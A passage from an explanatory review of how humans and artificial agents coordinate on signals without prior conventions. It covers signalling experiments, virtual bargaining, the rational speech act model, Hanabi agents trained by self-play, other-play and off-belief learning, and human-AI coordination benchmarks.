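The third row is less impressive than it looks. The same senders almost always marked the banana when there was only one, with or without the wall. When there were two bananas, they marked the scorpion about half the time, so they were often using a rule that depended on the number of bananas, which the receiver couldn't see. A receiver who expected senders to follow that rule every time could do no better, on average, than leave all the boxes shut. Senders took some account of what their partner could see, but many failed to allow for it fully, like the players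 who drew "up" and "down" on Galantucci's pad.

The wall also doesn't show that players cared about common ground as such. *Unconfounding Common Ground* sets a stricter test, in which both parties have the same information throughout and the only thing that varies is whether it is common. The wall doesn't meet this test because it takes the information away from the receiver. To meet it, an experimenter would have to let the receiver see the number of bananas while the sender believed the receiver could not, much as Fred and Barney each knew about Betty's visit without knowing that the other did.

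### The same game without a live partner

In a second experiment, Misyak and colleagues removed all contact between the players. Sixteen students placed tokens as senders in one session, and another sixteen interpreted them as receivers on a different day. Nobody learned whether a choice had been right. In the crucial rounds, senders marked the scorpion 56 per cent of the time and a banana 42 per cent. Receivers opened both unmarked boxes 45 per cent of the time, opened only the marked box 33 per cent, and did something else, such as opening just one unmarked box, the other 22 per cent.

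Senders still marked the scorpion less often when there was a wall (23 per cent) or only one axe (38 per cent), so they adapted to the situation without any feedback. About 72 per cent of participants used the reversed code at least once, but two people can't rely on a code they use only sometimes. Multiplying the shares for senders and receivers suggests that a random pair would use the same code about 39 per cent of the time and opposite codes, which lead the receiver to open a box with a scorpion in it, about 37 per cent of the time.

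The first experiment went much better, but feedback was not the only difference between the two. Players in the live game could watch the boxes open, and they may also have taken the task more seriously as communication.

### What the players would have agreed

Misyak and colleagues explain the reversals by what they call joint inference, in which each player works out which code makes most sense for both of them, given what they both know. They contrast this with learning by association, in which people link a signal to whatever usually accompanies it. Association would not easily explain how one token could take opposite meanings from one round to the next, particularly when players never found out whether they were right.

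Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, had already proposed more broadly that people make decisions together by acting on the agreement they would have reached if they could have discussed the matter. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, applies this theory to the banana game. The players start from what they both know about the available signals, the possible contents of the boxes and their shared goal, and set aside anything only one of them knows. Each then imagines which code they would have agreed on, and uses that code to send or interpret the signal.

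With one banana and one token, there are six ways to match the token's three positions with the banana's, as there were for the road worker's cards. For example, a token on the left could mean that the banana is in the middle. But here the code "put the token on the banana" stands out because it is easy to state, hard to mix up and works for any number of boxes, so two people discussing it would surely choose that one.

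Imagining an agreement also avoids an endless regress. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* points out that if the sender's best signal depends on how the receiver will read it, and the receiver's best reading depends on what the sender expects, more reasoning about each other's thoughts won't settle what either should do. If they each ask "what should we do?" instead, both players are answering the same question.

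*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* objects that no bargaining has taken place, so neither player has a reason to expect the other to stick to the bargain. It cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark about imaginary social contracts, that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". The objection seems right about what reason strictly requires, but it is weaker against virtual bargaining as a description of what people do. If people generally reason this way, each has good grounds to expect other people to do the same, but much weaker grounds to expect it of a machine.

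People also stop renegotiating their signals after a while. *The spontaneous creation of systems of conventions* describes a similar game in which groups developed codes that suited the situations they met first, then kept using them in new situations where they did not fit.

Chater thinks AI systems are a long way from bargaining of this kind. Some of his evidence is out of date, such as the language model GPT-3's answer that the sun has one eye, but his other argument has held up better. People can assume that others reason much as they do because they have similar brains and upbringings, but they can't assume the same of an AI system. A machine can easily do the arithmetic above, but it is harder for it to determine whether a human partner has done the same arithmetic. When two codes tie, the machine also has to pick the one that seems obvious to the human.

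Understanding a signal on first use depends largely on ordinary social knowledge. In one of Chater's examples, a woman at a crowded conference sees a colleague arrive, points to her own name badge and gestures towards the registration desk. The colleague understands that she is showing where the desk is. If the room were empty and the desk in plain sight, the same gesture would look more like a bossy instruction to go and register. A robot that recognised the badge and the desk could still confuse these two meanings.

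### Reasoning about why someone chose a signal

The rational speech act model gives a more precise account of how a listener can get more out of a signal than its literal meaning. The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced it in 2012. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only which intents each signal could stand for. A speaker chooses signals with that listener in mind, and a more sophisticated listener then works backwards from the speaker's choice. Leaving out the effort of producing each signal, the three steps are

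L₀(*i* | *s*) ∝ ⟦*s*⟧(*i*) × P(*i*)

S₁(*s* | *i*) ∝ L₀(*i* | *s*)^α

L₁(*i* | *s*) ∝ S₁(*s* | *i*) × P(*i*)

Here *i* is an intent and *s* is a signal. P(*i*) is how likely the intent was before the signal, and ⟦*s*⟧(*i*) is 1 if the signal could mean that intent and 0 if it couldn't. α measures how strongly the speaker favours the clearest signal.

Suppose the road worker has mislaid the cards and is equally likely to want the robot to wait or to turn back. A raised palm could mean either, while a circling finger could only mean "turn back". A literal listener who sees the palm gives each meaning a probability of 50 per cent. But a worker who wanted the robot to turn back would probably have circled a finger. With α = 1, such a worker raises a palm only one time in three, whereas a worker who wants the robot to wait always does. When it sees a palm, the robot should therefore give "wait"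 a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 75 per cent.

If α is 4, the same calculation gives 94 per cent. So the robot also needs a realistic estimate of how careful people are. If it assumes α = 4 but the worker behaves as if α = 1, it will predict misreading the palm about one time in eighteen but will misread it one time in four.

This reasoning works only if some signals already fit some meanings better than others. If every signal could equally well mean anything, the literal listener learns nothing from any of them, the speaker has no reason to prefer one, and the second listener learns nothing either. With the road worker's three cards, the listener would still guess each intent correctly one time in three, however many rounds of reasoning the two parties went through.

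The simple model can't explain the banana game either if a token has to mean "banana here". But in a 2016 extension by Leon Bergen, Roger Levy and Goodman, the listener can be unsure of the code. Suppose the receiver knows there are two bananas and thinks the token is equally likely to mark a banana or the scorpion. Marking the scorpion shows what is in every box, while marking a banana leaves two possible places for the scorpion. After one round of reasoning, the receiver gives the marked box a 1/2 chance of holding the scorpion, up from 1/3 before the signal. Further rounds amplify the small difference in how informative the codes are. With α = 2, the chance rises to 2/3 after the second round and 8/9 after the third. If there is one banana and two scorpions, the same steps favour marking the banana.

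This version still predicts that senders will mark the scorpion when the receiver has only one axe, because that signal gives more information, but most senders didn't. To match what they did, the speaker in the model would have to take into account what the receiver will do with the information, as well as how much the signal gives. Similarly, a robot that interprets people needs to know what they are trying to achieve, not just what their signals could stand for.

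### Signals that resemble their meanings

A signal can be understood on first use if it resembles what it means. Miming throwing a ball, for example, rules out most other meanings before either party does any further reasoning. Fay, Arbib and Garrod (2013), in *How to Bootstrap a Human Communication System*, tested how much resemblance helps by asking people to convey a set of items without words, using only gestures, only sounds, or both. Gesture was more successful and faster than sound, and adding sounds to gestures didn't improve on gesture alone.

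Fay, Lister and colleagues (2014), in *Creating a communication system from scratch*, repeated the comparison with 41 pairs, who played twelve games each and swapped roles after every game. They had to convey 18 emotions, actions and objects, and the receiver chose from a list of 24. Pairs who could gesture scored close to the maximum. Pairs who could only make sounds did much worse, though they improved with practice. At first they did best with emotions and similar states, perhaps because some of these have a sound of their own, such as a yawn for "tired", whereas it is hard to think of a sound for "mud".

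Adding sounds to gestures made them slightly less successful for actions, possibly because the noise distracted the receiver from a good mime. Gesture suits actions well, which is encouraging for signals of intent, but the task was to name an action, such as "chasing", rather than to announce an intention to do it.

People can misunderstand even a good mime the first time they see it. In a series of miming games, one player clawed at the air to convey "predator", and her partner understood. When they swapped roles, the partner lumbered about with her arms out, threw them up in fright and mimed running away, but the first player guessed wrong. By the ninth game, both were using a shortened version of the lumbering walk.

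Drawings change in a similar way. In an earlier experiment that Fay and colleagues describe, a player first conveyed "theatre" by drawing a stage with curtains, actors and an audience. By the sixth game, a line and two circles were enough. People who drew repeatedly without a partner made their drawings more complicated, so the simplification seems to come from interaction rather than practice alone.

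The meaning of a resemblance also depends on the alternatives the receiver is choosing between. In *The Influence of Shared Visual Context on the Successful Emergence of Conventions*, Müller, Winters and Morin (2019) asked senders to use black-and-white symbols to convey one of four colours to a receiver, who could see all four. Pairs did better when the sender could also see all four than when the sender saw only the target, even though nobody told them which answers were right. A sender who knows the alternatives can pick a symbol that distinguishes the target from them. A person signalling to a machine may not know which alternatives it is choosing between. The person also cannot be sure that a machine without arms will recognise a mimed throw as a throw.

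### Can conventions form without reasoning about minds?

The psychologist Dale Barr thinks theorists have exaggerated how much people need to reason about one another. In experiments he cites, listeners considered objects even when they could tell the speaker didn't know about them. If people ignore common ground this often and still understand each other, perhaps conventions don't depend on common ground.

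*Establishing conventional communication systems* (Barr, 2004) simulated agents that had four signals, four meanings and no information about what other agents believed. The agents met in pairs, found out whether each signal had worked, and adjusted their own codes. With one learning rule, every population ended up sharing a single code. Populations of 10,000 agents took an average of 178 rounds of meetings to do this, and in that time no agent could have met more than 2 per cent of the others.

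Under a second learning rule, populations of 100 agents agreed fastest when each agent remembered only its current encounter and the two before it. If agents remembered more than ten encounters, the population never fully agreed within the time allowed, because old encounters reflected codes that others had since abandoned. Larger populations mostly failed to agree under this rule, but 1,000 agents usually succeeded if each dealt with only about nine neighbours. Some populations instead split into regional dialects.

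These results show that a community can reach a convention without common knowledge of it, but they don't explain how a signal works the first time. Two of Barr's agents with unrelated codes would succeed about one time in four, as the 1/*n* rule predicts. Barr accepts that mutual expectations are the better guide for someone who meets a series of isolated partners. His result is useful where the same people and robots meet often and errors do little harm, since the robots would need no understanding of human minds, but it doesn't help a pedestrian who meets a robot for the first time.

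Barr's agents also depend on being told whether they succeeded. Blythe and Fisch (2025), in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, see a paradox in this, because if a sender can already show what a signal meant, for instance by pointing, the pair can communicate without the new signal. Their model has no such feedback. Before each signal, the sender and receiver have similar expectations about the topic. The receiver combines these expectations with memories of how people have used the signal, picks a meaning and assumes it was right.

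A code can still emerge because individuals differ. Take two agents that use a particular signal for some meaning with frequencies φ + ε and φ − ε, where φ is their average, and suppose there is only one rival signal. In a simplified version of the model, the average changes at a rate of

ε²(2φ − 1)

Each agent shifts its usage towards the other's. The agent that uses the more popular of the two signals less shifts faster, so that signal becomes more common. If the agents are identical, ε is zero and neither changes.

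For a large, well-connected population, Blythe and Fisch derive the condition

λα < C(1 − V)(A − (1 − V)/(1 + V))

On the left, λ is how fast memories fade and α is now how much variety agents expect in the signals for each meaning. On the right, C is how much the likely topics change from one encounter to the next, A is how closely the two parties' expectations match, and V is how much individuals differ. C, A and V are each at most 1. If V is 0.2, then (1 − V)/(1 + V) is 2/3, so A must be above 2/3 for any code to emerge.

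This makes the model more compatible with joint inference than it first appears. Its agents already tend to expect the same topics, though they don't work out what their partners believe. Blythe and Fisch attribute these shared expectations to a human capacity for sharing attention and goals. The two accounts still differ on whether people must also know that their expectations match. The banana game doesn't settle that, because the wall changed both what the receiver knew and what was common knowledge.

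A machine could meet the condition without any theory of other minds if it had learned what people are likely to be signalling about in a given place, though it would still need many encounters. A fleet of identical robots that pooled everything they learned could not start a code among themselves this way, because their V would be zero and the right-hand side would be at most zero.

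## Can artificial agents coordinate with partners they have never met?

Artificial agents can coordinate with strangers if they are trained to, though so far they do this better with other machines than with people. Agents that have trained only with themselves usually fail with new partners. In the card game Hanabi, one kind of agent averaged 24 points out of 25 with the partner it had trained with, but 2.5 with separately trained agents of the same kind.

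### Learning a code from reward

Blythe and Fisch's identical robots couldn't start a code by pooling their memories, but machines can instead learn one through rewards. Researchers usually train two neural networks by having them play a reference game. The sender outputs a symbol for a target picture, and both networks earn a reward if the receiver picks that picture.

At first, the sender and receiver both choose at random. Suppose the sender outputs symbol 7 for a dog and the receiver happens to pick the dog. The training algorithm then makes both choices slightly more likely in future. The pair succeeds a little more often as a result, which strengthens the link between symbol 7 and dogs again, and after enough rounds the pair has a code.

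*From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern version of this method to a 2017 paper by Lazaridou and colleagues. The codes in that early work were effective, but the parts of a message often didn't correspond to parts of its meaning the way "red" and "circle" do in "red circle". Much later research tried to produce codes with more structure, which is a separate problem from whether a stranger could use them.

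As in Lewis's game, any code that works for the pair earns the same reward, even if nobody else could read it.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob can't. Alice can signal with a light bulb, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or quit, which earns 1 point. Bob then either guesses, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or quits, which earns half a point.

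The researchers trained ten pairs by self-play. Every pair learned to use the light and scored 10. But "on" meant cat in some pairs and dog in others, so when the researchers swapped partners, the new pairs scored 10 about half the time and −10 the rest. Removing the barrier would have earned 5 points with any sensible partner. Self-play gave the agents no reason to learn to do this, because the light always worked with the partner they trained with.

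### Language models that invent token codes

Language models can invent a code without retraining, by reasoning about what has worked so far. Talebirad and colleagues had two copies of one model, GPT-5.4 mini, play a reference game for 200 rounds. The eight objects were each red or blue, circular or square, and small or large. In each round, both agents saw four of the objects, and the sender used a short string of letters to indicate one of them. Both then learned which object had been the target. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

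Every agent could see its last 20 rounds. The researchers varied what else the agents could remember and measured accuracy over the last 50 rounds with 27 possible messages.

| What the agents had besides the last 20 rounds | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A public table of messages that had worked | 83% |
| Nothing | 66% |
| A private notebook, rewritten every round | 65% |
| A private list, edited one entry at a time | 53% |
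| The same list, plus a note for general rules | 46% |

The public table worked best, but it was close to giving the agents a shared dictionary. The private lists worked poorly because old and conflicting entries piled up. The note for general rules was meant to hold insights such as "the first letter shows the colour", but the agents filled it with reminders of their instructions.

The notebook helped more when 25 two-letter messages were available. Pairs with notebooks then averaged 87 per cent, and pairs without them averaged 75 per cent. With exactly eight messages for the eight objects, both kinds of pair averaged 54 per cent, and individual runs either went fairly well or got stuck. If the sender used one message for two objects early on, the pair rarely started using the message left over. This is the partial pooling expected in Lewis's game, and spare messages make it easier to escape.

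Even 87 per cent is modest for this task. A sender could assign eight different messages at the start, and a receiver could record each one's meaning as it came up. If every object is equally likely to be the target, all eight take about 22 rounds on average to come up, and after that the pair need never make another mistake. Some senders in the experiment instead reassigned messages that were already working, which made their partners' notes wrong.

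The scores also overstate how well some of the codes distinguish objects. In the pairs with no extra memory, three-quarters of the objects shared their most common message with another object. The receiver often still chose correctly because only one of the two was among the four objects shown.

Most of these settings had one to three runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Because both agents were copies of one model and learned together, this was still a form of self-play. It shows that language models can agree on names for objects with a familiar partner, which is much easier than conveying an intent to a stranger.

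### Hanabi

Hanabi comes closer to testing intent. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players see their partner's cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5, and the pair has to build a stack of each colour in order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or spends a token to give a hint. A hint names a colour or number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The score is the number of cards successfully played, up to 25, but three failed plays end the game, usually with a score of zero.

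A hint can literally convey only a colour or a number, but players often need it to mean "play this card now" or "don't throw this away". Agents trained by self-play develop their own conventions for this. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes an agent that hinted one particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card. A separately trained partner took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

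### Other-play and the odd lever

Other-play changes self-play so that arbitrary codes are useless during training and agents don't learn them. Its inventors explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, but the players earn the payoff only if they pull the same lever.

Suppose two agents score only if they pull the same lever, and a match is worth 1 point on any of nine levers and 0.9 on a tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, because it can count on its copy to choose the same one. Two agents trained separately would match one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. If both pulled the tenth lever, they would score 0.9.

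To find the odd lever, other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. Here, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. In each practice round, the algorithm picks one of these reshufflings at random and applies it to the partner's choices. An agent that favours one of the nine levers therefore matches its partner only one time in nine. The reshuffling never moves the odd lever, so an agent that favours it matches its partner every time. Ordinary training by reward then teaches the agent to choose the odd lever.

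Self-play looks for the pair of strategies, π¹ and π², with the highest expected score J(π¹, π²). Other-play looks instead for

π* = arg max E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ

Φ is the set of symmetries, φ(π²) is the partner's strategy after relabelling, and E is the average over all relabellings. This average is 1/9 for any one of the nine levers and 0.9 for the odd lever. Other-play would choose the odd lever even if its reward were only 0.12.

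This is a kind of focal point, but it depends only on the payoffs. People might choose the lever nearest the door, while other-play is designed to ignore such cues. It also cannot produce a code when everything is symmetrical. If the road worker's three cards are interchangeable, every perfect code scores 1/3 after relabelling, unless something such as the energy each signal takes distinguishes the cards.

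The algorithm needs a list of the symmetries in advance because it can't otherwise distinguish arbitrary labels from meaningful ones. If the list omits a symmetry, agents can still build a private code on it. If the list includes a false one, training scrambles information that the agents need. Two robots that meet head-on in an empty warehouse can treat left and right as interchangeable, but they can't on a public road.

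Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. Ten interchangeable items could be relabelled in more than 3.6 million. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that designers may be unable to list, or even know, every symmetry of a large, realistic problem. They used only five or ten of Hanabi's 120 relabellings and built agents that average their decision over the relabelled versions of each situation. These agents scored 15.5 and 16.1 with separately trained partners, compared with 15.3 for agents trained by other-play on the full set. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but using a partial list did not lower the scores.

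Other-play had itself raised that score from 2.5. In agents that also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable, it raised the score from 17.7 to 22.1. Some private codes survived, though. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours can't disrupt that code, because the code treats all colours alike.

The inventors also tested their agent with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. They ran out of lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent, but kept the points they had already earned. When the two agents were compared on the same deck, the other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in three. The test was small, but it used real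 people, which later work has often avoided.

### When two answers are equally good

Other-play can still leave strangers with a choice between two equally good strategies. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* formalizes the problem of coordinating without shared labels, called label-free coordination, and demonstrates this ambiguity with a second lever game. The game has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other did.

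In the first round, the players can only guess. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they have to guess again. Either plan earns 0.5 points on average, because wins and losses cancel out in the first round, and half the time the players are guaranteed a point in the second. The two plans score equally under other-play, so some training runs learn to repeat and others learn to switch. When a repeater meets a switcher, every match in the first round guarantees a miss in the second, and they lose 0.5 points on average.

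The natural fix is a rule for breaking ties between strategies. In one version, each designer trains up to 32 strategies, scores them with a randomly generated neural network that all the designers share, and keeps the one with the highest score. Agents trained this way coordinated almost perfectly. The paper also proves that other-play with a tie-breaking rule is the best possible solution to the label-free problem.

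But the designers had to share the random network beforehand, which is the kind of arbitrary agreement that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. The paper therefore concludes that the label-free problem is the wrong target. It suggests letting designers agree on general ideas but not on details such as code or random seeds, and acknowledges that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

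A preference for simple strategies might count as a general idea, and it would favour repeating over switching. Most people would probably repeat too. In another of the paper's examples, two agents have pulled different levers and one of them should now change, but no way of deciding which would seem natural. Other-play still assigns the change to one of them, whereas two sensible strangers would have to choose at random and try again.

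### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, from the paper with the cat and dog example, prevents private codes by changing how an agent interprets its partner's actions. An agent normally learns to infer what an action reveals from how its partner behaves. Under off-belief learning, it interprets past actions as if a fixed, simple player had taken them. At the first level, that player acts completely at random. The agent still assumes that everyone will play well from now on.

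Suppose Alice has turned on the light. A random player would do so just as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from it. Guessing would earn him ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 on average, so he does better to quit for half a point. Alice can foresee that turning on the light will earn 0.5, quitting will earn 1, and removing the barrier will earn 10 − 5 = 5. She therefore removes the barrier, and so does every other agent trained this way.

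The assumption about the partner's future actions is essential. An older method treats those actions as random too. Alice would then quit, because she gains nothing by paying to show the pet to someone who will guess at random.

In general, the agent scores each action *a* by

Q(*a* | *h*) = Σ P₀(*w* | *h*) × V₁(*a*, *w*)

Here *h* is everything the agent has seen, and the sum runs over every situation *w* it could be in. P₀(*w* | *h*) is the probability of that situation, assuming the fixed player took all the past actions. V₁(*a*, *w*) is the reward the pair can expect if the agent now does *a* and everyone then follows the new strategy. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest Q. Hu and colleagues prove that a given fixed player leads to only one such strategy, so agents trained separately should end up compatible.

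The higher levels reintroduce conventions in a controlled way. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them. A level 1 agent that is told a card is green infers only that the card is green. But level 1 agents tend to hint at useful cards, so a level 2 agent can infer that the green card is probably worth playing. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way.

The researchers compared average Hanabi scores with three kinds of partner. The last was a network trained to copy human players.

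| Agent | Partner it trained with | Separately trained partner | Copy of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

Level 1 agents, which take every hint literally, came within about three points of the best scores. So a private code raises an agent's score by about three points with its own partner and can lower it by more than twenty with a stranger. Most of the benefit of looking beyond a hint's literal meaning came at level 2, and levels 3 and 4 added less than a point when the partner was a model that imitates human players.

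The proof holds only if the players take turns. In the lever game, the two players act at the same time, and off-belief learning does no better than self-play. A designer can get around this by pretending that one player moves first, but the result may depend on which player is chosen, so strangers would have to agree on that too. The same problem arises when a pedestrian and a car set off at the same time. Hu and colleagues also note that people, unlike their agents, adapt to each other and introduce conventions during a game.

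### Human-like partners

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard test of how well agents play Hanabi with human-like partners. The researchers built these partners, which they call human proxies, in two steps. They first trained a network to predict players' moves in 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live. Networks trained only to copy people were brittle, and pairs of them lost all three lives in 11 to 18 per cent of games. The researchers then trained the networks further through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. After that, the proxies almost never lost all their lives, and their first choice of move still matched the human player's 63 per cent of the time.

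Anyone can enter an agent, which plays 1,000 games with proxies that the organisers keep on their own server. These were the first two-player results, from June 2025.

| Agent playing with the proxies | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 | 22 |
| Agent trained to partner a copy of human players | 19.4 | 20 |
| Other-play | 13.9 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 14 |
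| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Proxies playing together | 22.8 | 23 |

The best agent was trained without human games, yet it came within two points of the proxies' own score. Other-play's median is much higher than its mean because many of its games scored well and others scored zero. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, scored zero in at least half its games. Telling it the conventions nearly doubled its mean, though it played only 100 games. In three-player games, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 14.5 with or without the conventions and beat every other entrant, but off-belief learning was not entered.

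The level 4 agents had scored only 16.8 with the earlier human proxy. Part of the improvement probably comes from the partners, since the new proxies are less likely to play badly in an unfamiliar position.

No people took part in these tests, though Dizdarević and colleagues themselves regard games with people as the ultimate check on their proxies. The proxies also imitate a particular kind of person, since players on hanab.live follow the H-Group conventions, a published collection of strategies that they learn and combine. An agent that does well with these proxies has adapted to partners who already share conventions. This skill is useful, but it differs from working out signals with a partner when neither has any conventions.

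### How much players read into a hint

A Hanabi score doesn't show how much of a pair's success came from reading between the lines. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure this directly. For every card that someone plays, they calculate how likely it was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Suppose the hints show that a card is red or blue and isn't a 1, and that only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. If eight unseen cards fit the hints and three of them are playable, the card should fail with probability 5/8. Then

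convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

If the partner's choices of hint conveyed nothing beyond their literal content, the gap between the expected and actual rates of failed plays would be zero over many fairly shuffled games. In human pairs from hanab.live, the expected rate was 31 per cent and the actual rate was 5 per cent, a gap of 26 percentage points. Pairs of simple rule-based agents had a gap of about zero, mostly because they played only cards they knew to be safe.

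The researchers also reanalysed a 2017 experiment in which 228 people played with three hand-written agents. The people took similar risks with all three, choosing cards that would be expected to fail about 40 per cent of the time. Their plays failed 14 and 18 per cent of the time with the two agents that chose each hint by considering how the person would respond, and 34 per cent with the third, which didn't consider this. Yet the third agent's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand. As in the banana game, success depended on what the receiver would do with the information.

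The failures were worst for cards that no hint had pointed to. Human pairs rarely played such cards, and failed 22 per cent of the time when they did, compared with a literal prediction of 69 per cent. People with an AI partner failed 84 per cent of the time, compared with a prediction of 72 per cent. They may have been acting on messages the AI never sent. The gap alone doesn't prove this, and the two groups also differed in experience.

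Off-belief learning gives agents some of the same conventions as people. The gap was about 2 points for level 1 agents and 22 for level 5. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) looked for what the agents still lacked. On the conventions that people and agents shared, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. Most of the remaining difference came from hints that point to one card to get the partner to play another. After a colour hint of this kind, people's plays failed 61 percentage points less often than predicted, compared with 14 points for level 5 agents.

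Such plays made up less than 3 per cent of the human total. Level 5 agents averaged 24.2 points together without them, while the human games averaged 18.5. But an agent that never learned this kind of hint could easily misread a person who used it.

### Newer models and live players

More recent language models play Hanabi better, though the published tests lag well behind the newest models. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points when every player was a copy of the same model. These scores can't be compared with those from the 2025 challenge, because teams in the 2026 tests kept their points when they ran out of lives.

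The same researchers ran one small test with mixed teams, in which the models had to keep their own notes on the game. Teams of only OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only xAI's Grok 3 mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one of five o4-mini players with Grok 3 mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. The mixed teams scored between the two models' usual scores, whereas self-play agents' scores collapse when they play with an unfamiliar partner. One likely reason for the difference is that both models had been trained on similar text about the game and neither had practised a private code. The test covered only one pair of models, so other pairs may do worse.

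Recent tests with live players mostly use Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup in a shared kitchen. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a test in which 40 people played one-minute games with unfamiliar agents. When playing with people, agents trained with varied, imperfect partners scored higher and got in the way less than agents trained by older methods. Most agents still did worse with people than with other agents, which the paper attributes to differences in the players' experience with the game.

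*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026) describes a larger test in which 73 people played with each of six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The paper concludes that agents coordinate better with people when the agents have trained in varied kitchens as well as with varied partners.

In Overcooked, both players can see the whole kitchen but cannot give hints, so a cook can show an intention only by acting on it, for example by carrying an onion towards a particular pot. A higher score could mean that the agent has become better at understanding such movements or at making its own plans obvious. It could equally mean that the agent has learned to keep out of the way and do whatever job is left, which would make it a good partner even without shared signals.

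## Can shared costs and frequencies replace a convention?

Two strangers can arrive at the same code without a convention if they both know which signals take more effort and which intents are more common. Each can then work out that the easiest signal should stand for the most common intent. Artificial agents have done this with five intents and understood strangers more than nine times in ten. With ten intents and simulated bodies, they understood strangers at most 61 per cent of the time.

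### Cheap signals for common intents

Suppose the road worker signals by lifting a finger, a hand or a whole arm, which cost 1, 2 and 3 units of effort. The worker wants the robot to wait 50 per cent of the time, pass 30 per cent and turn back 20 per cent. If cheap signals go to common intents, the average effort per message is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7

The reverse order costs 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3, and the other four perfect codes fall in between.

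The code with the lowest expected cost is unique because any other code gives some intent a higher-cost signal than a rarer intent. If the two intents have probabilities *p* and *q*, with *p* > *q*, swapping their signals lowers the expected cost by (*p* − *q*) times the difference between the signals' costs. Two designers who never meet will end up with the same code if they both keep making such swaps.

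The agreement fails if two intents are equally common. If "pass" and "turn back" each come up 25 per cent of the time, swapping their signals saves nothing, and two codes tie at 1.75 units. Strangers would still agree on "wait", but half the time they would assign the other two signals in opposite ways, so on average 75 per cent of messages would get through. Near-ties are almost as bad. At 26 and 24 per cent, the right order saves only 0.02 units, which a person would hardly notice.

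Both parties must also assume the same message frequencies. A robot from a site where "turn back" was more common than "pass" would misread both signals, and therefore half the worker's messages, even though neither party had reasoned incorrectly. The worker must also care enough about being understood. Lifting an arm takes 2 more units of effort than lifting a finger, so a worker who values getting "turn back" across at less than 2 units wouldn't bother to lift an arm.

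### Ten intents and a robot arm

Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, tested the idea on ten agents with simulated four-jointed robot arms. The agents moved their arms to signal ten intents, such as "yes", "turn left" and "come here". The intents followed a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common intent comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on.

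Training minimised a combination of errors and effort:

loss = −log P(correct intent | movement) + *k* × energy

The first term is large when the receiver gives the correct intent a low probability. Energy depends on how sharply the joints change speed, and *k* sets the weight given to energy.

Training partners came to understand each other almost perfectly, but agents did badly with partners they hadn't trained with. The researchers therefore trained a new observer to learn what the agents' movements meant by watching eight of them, then tested it on the other two. The observer hadn't seen those two before, but it had far more preparation than a passer-by would.

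They also varied whether the receivers saw the whole movement or a single number for its energy. In some runs, the senders first practised using as little energy as possible for every intent, so that all ten started at similar levels.

| What the training partner saw | What the new observer saw | Success without low-energy practice | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy only | Whole movement | 34% | 35% |
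| Energy only | Energy only | 55% | 56% |
| Whole movement | Whole movement | 30% | 56% |
| Whole movement | Energy only | 61% | 56% |

The first method showed training partners only the energy, so that senders would use energy to convey meaning. The new observer, who watched whole movements, scored 34 per cent, the same as always guessing the most common intent. Adding the low-energy practice raised the score only to 35 per cent.

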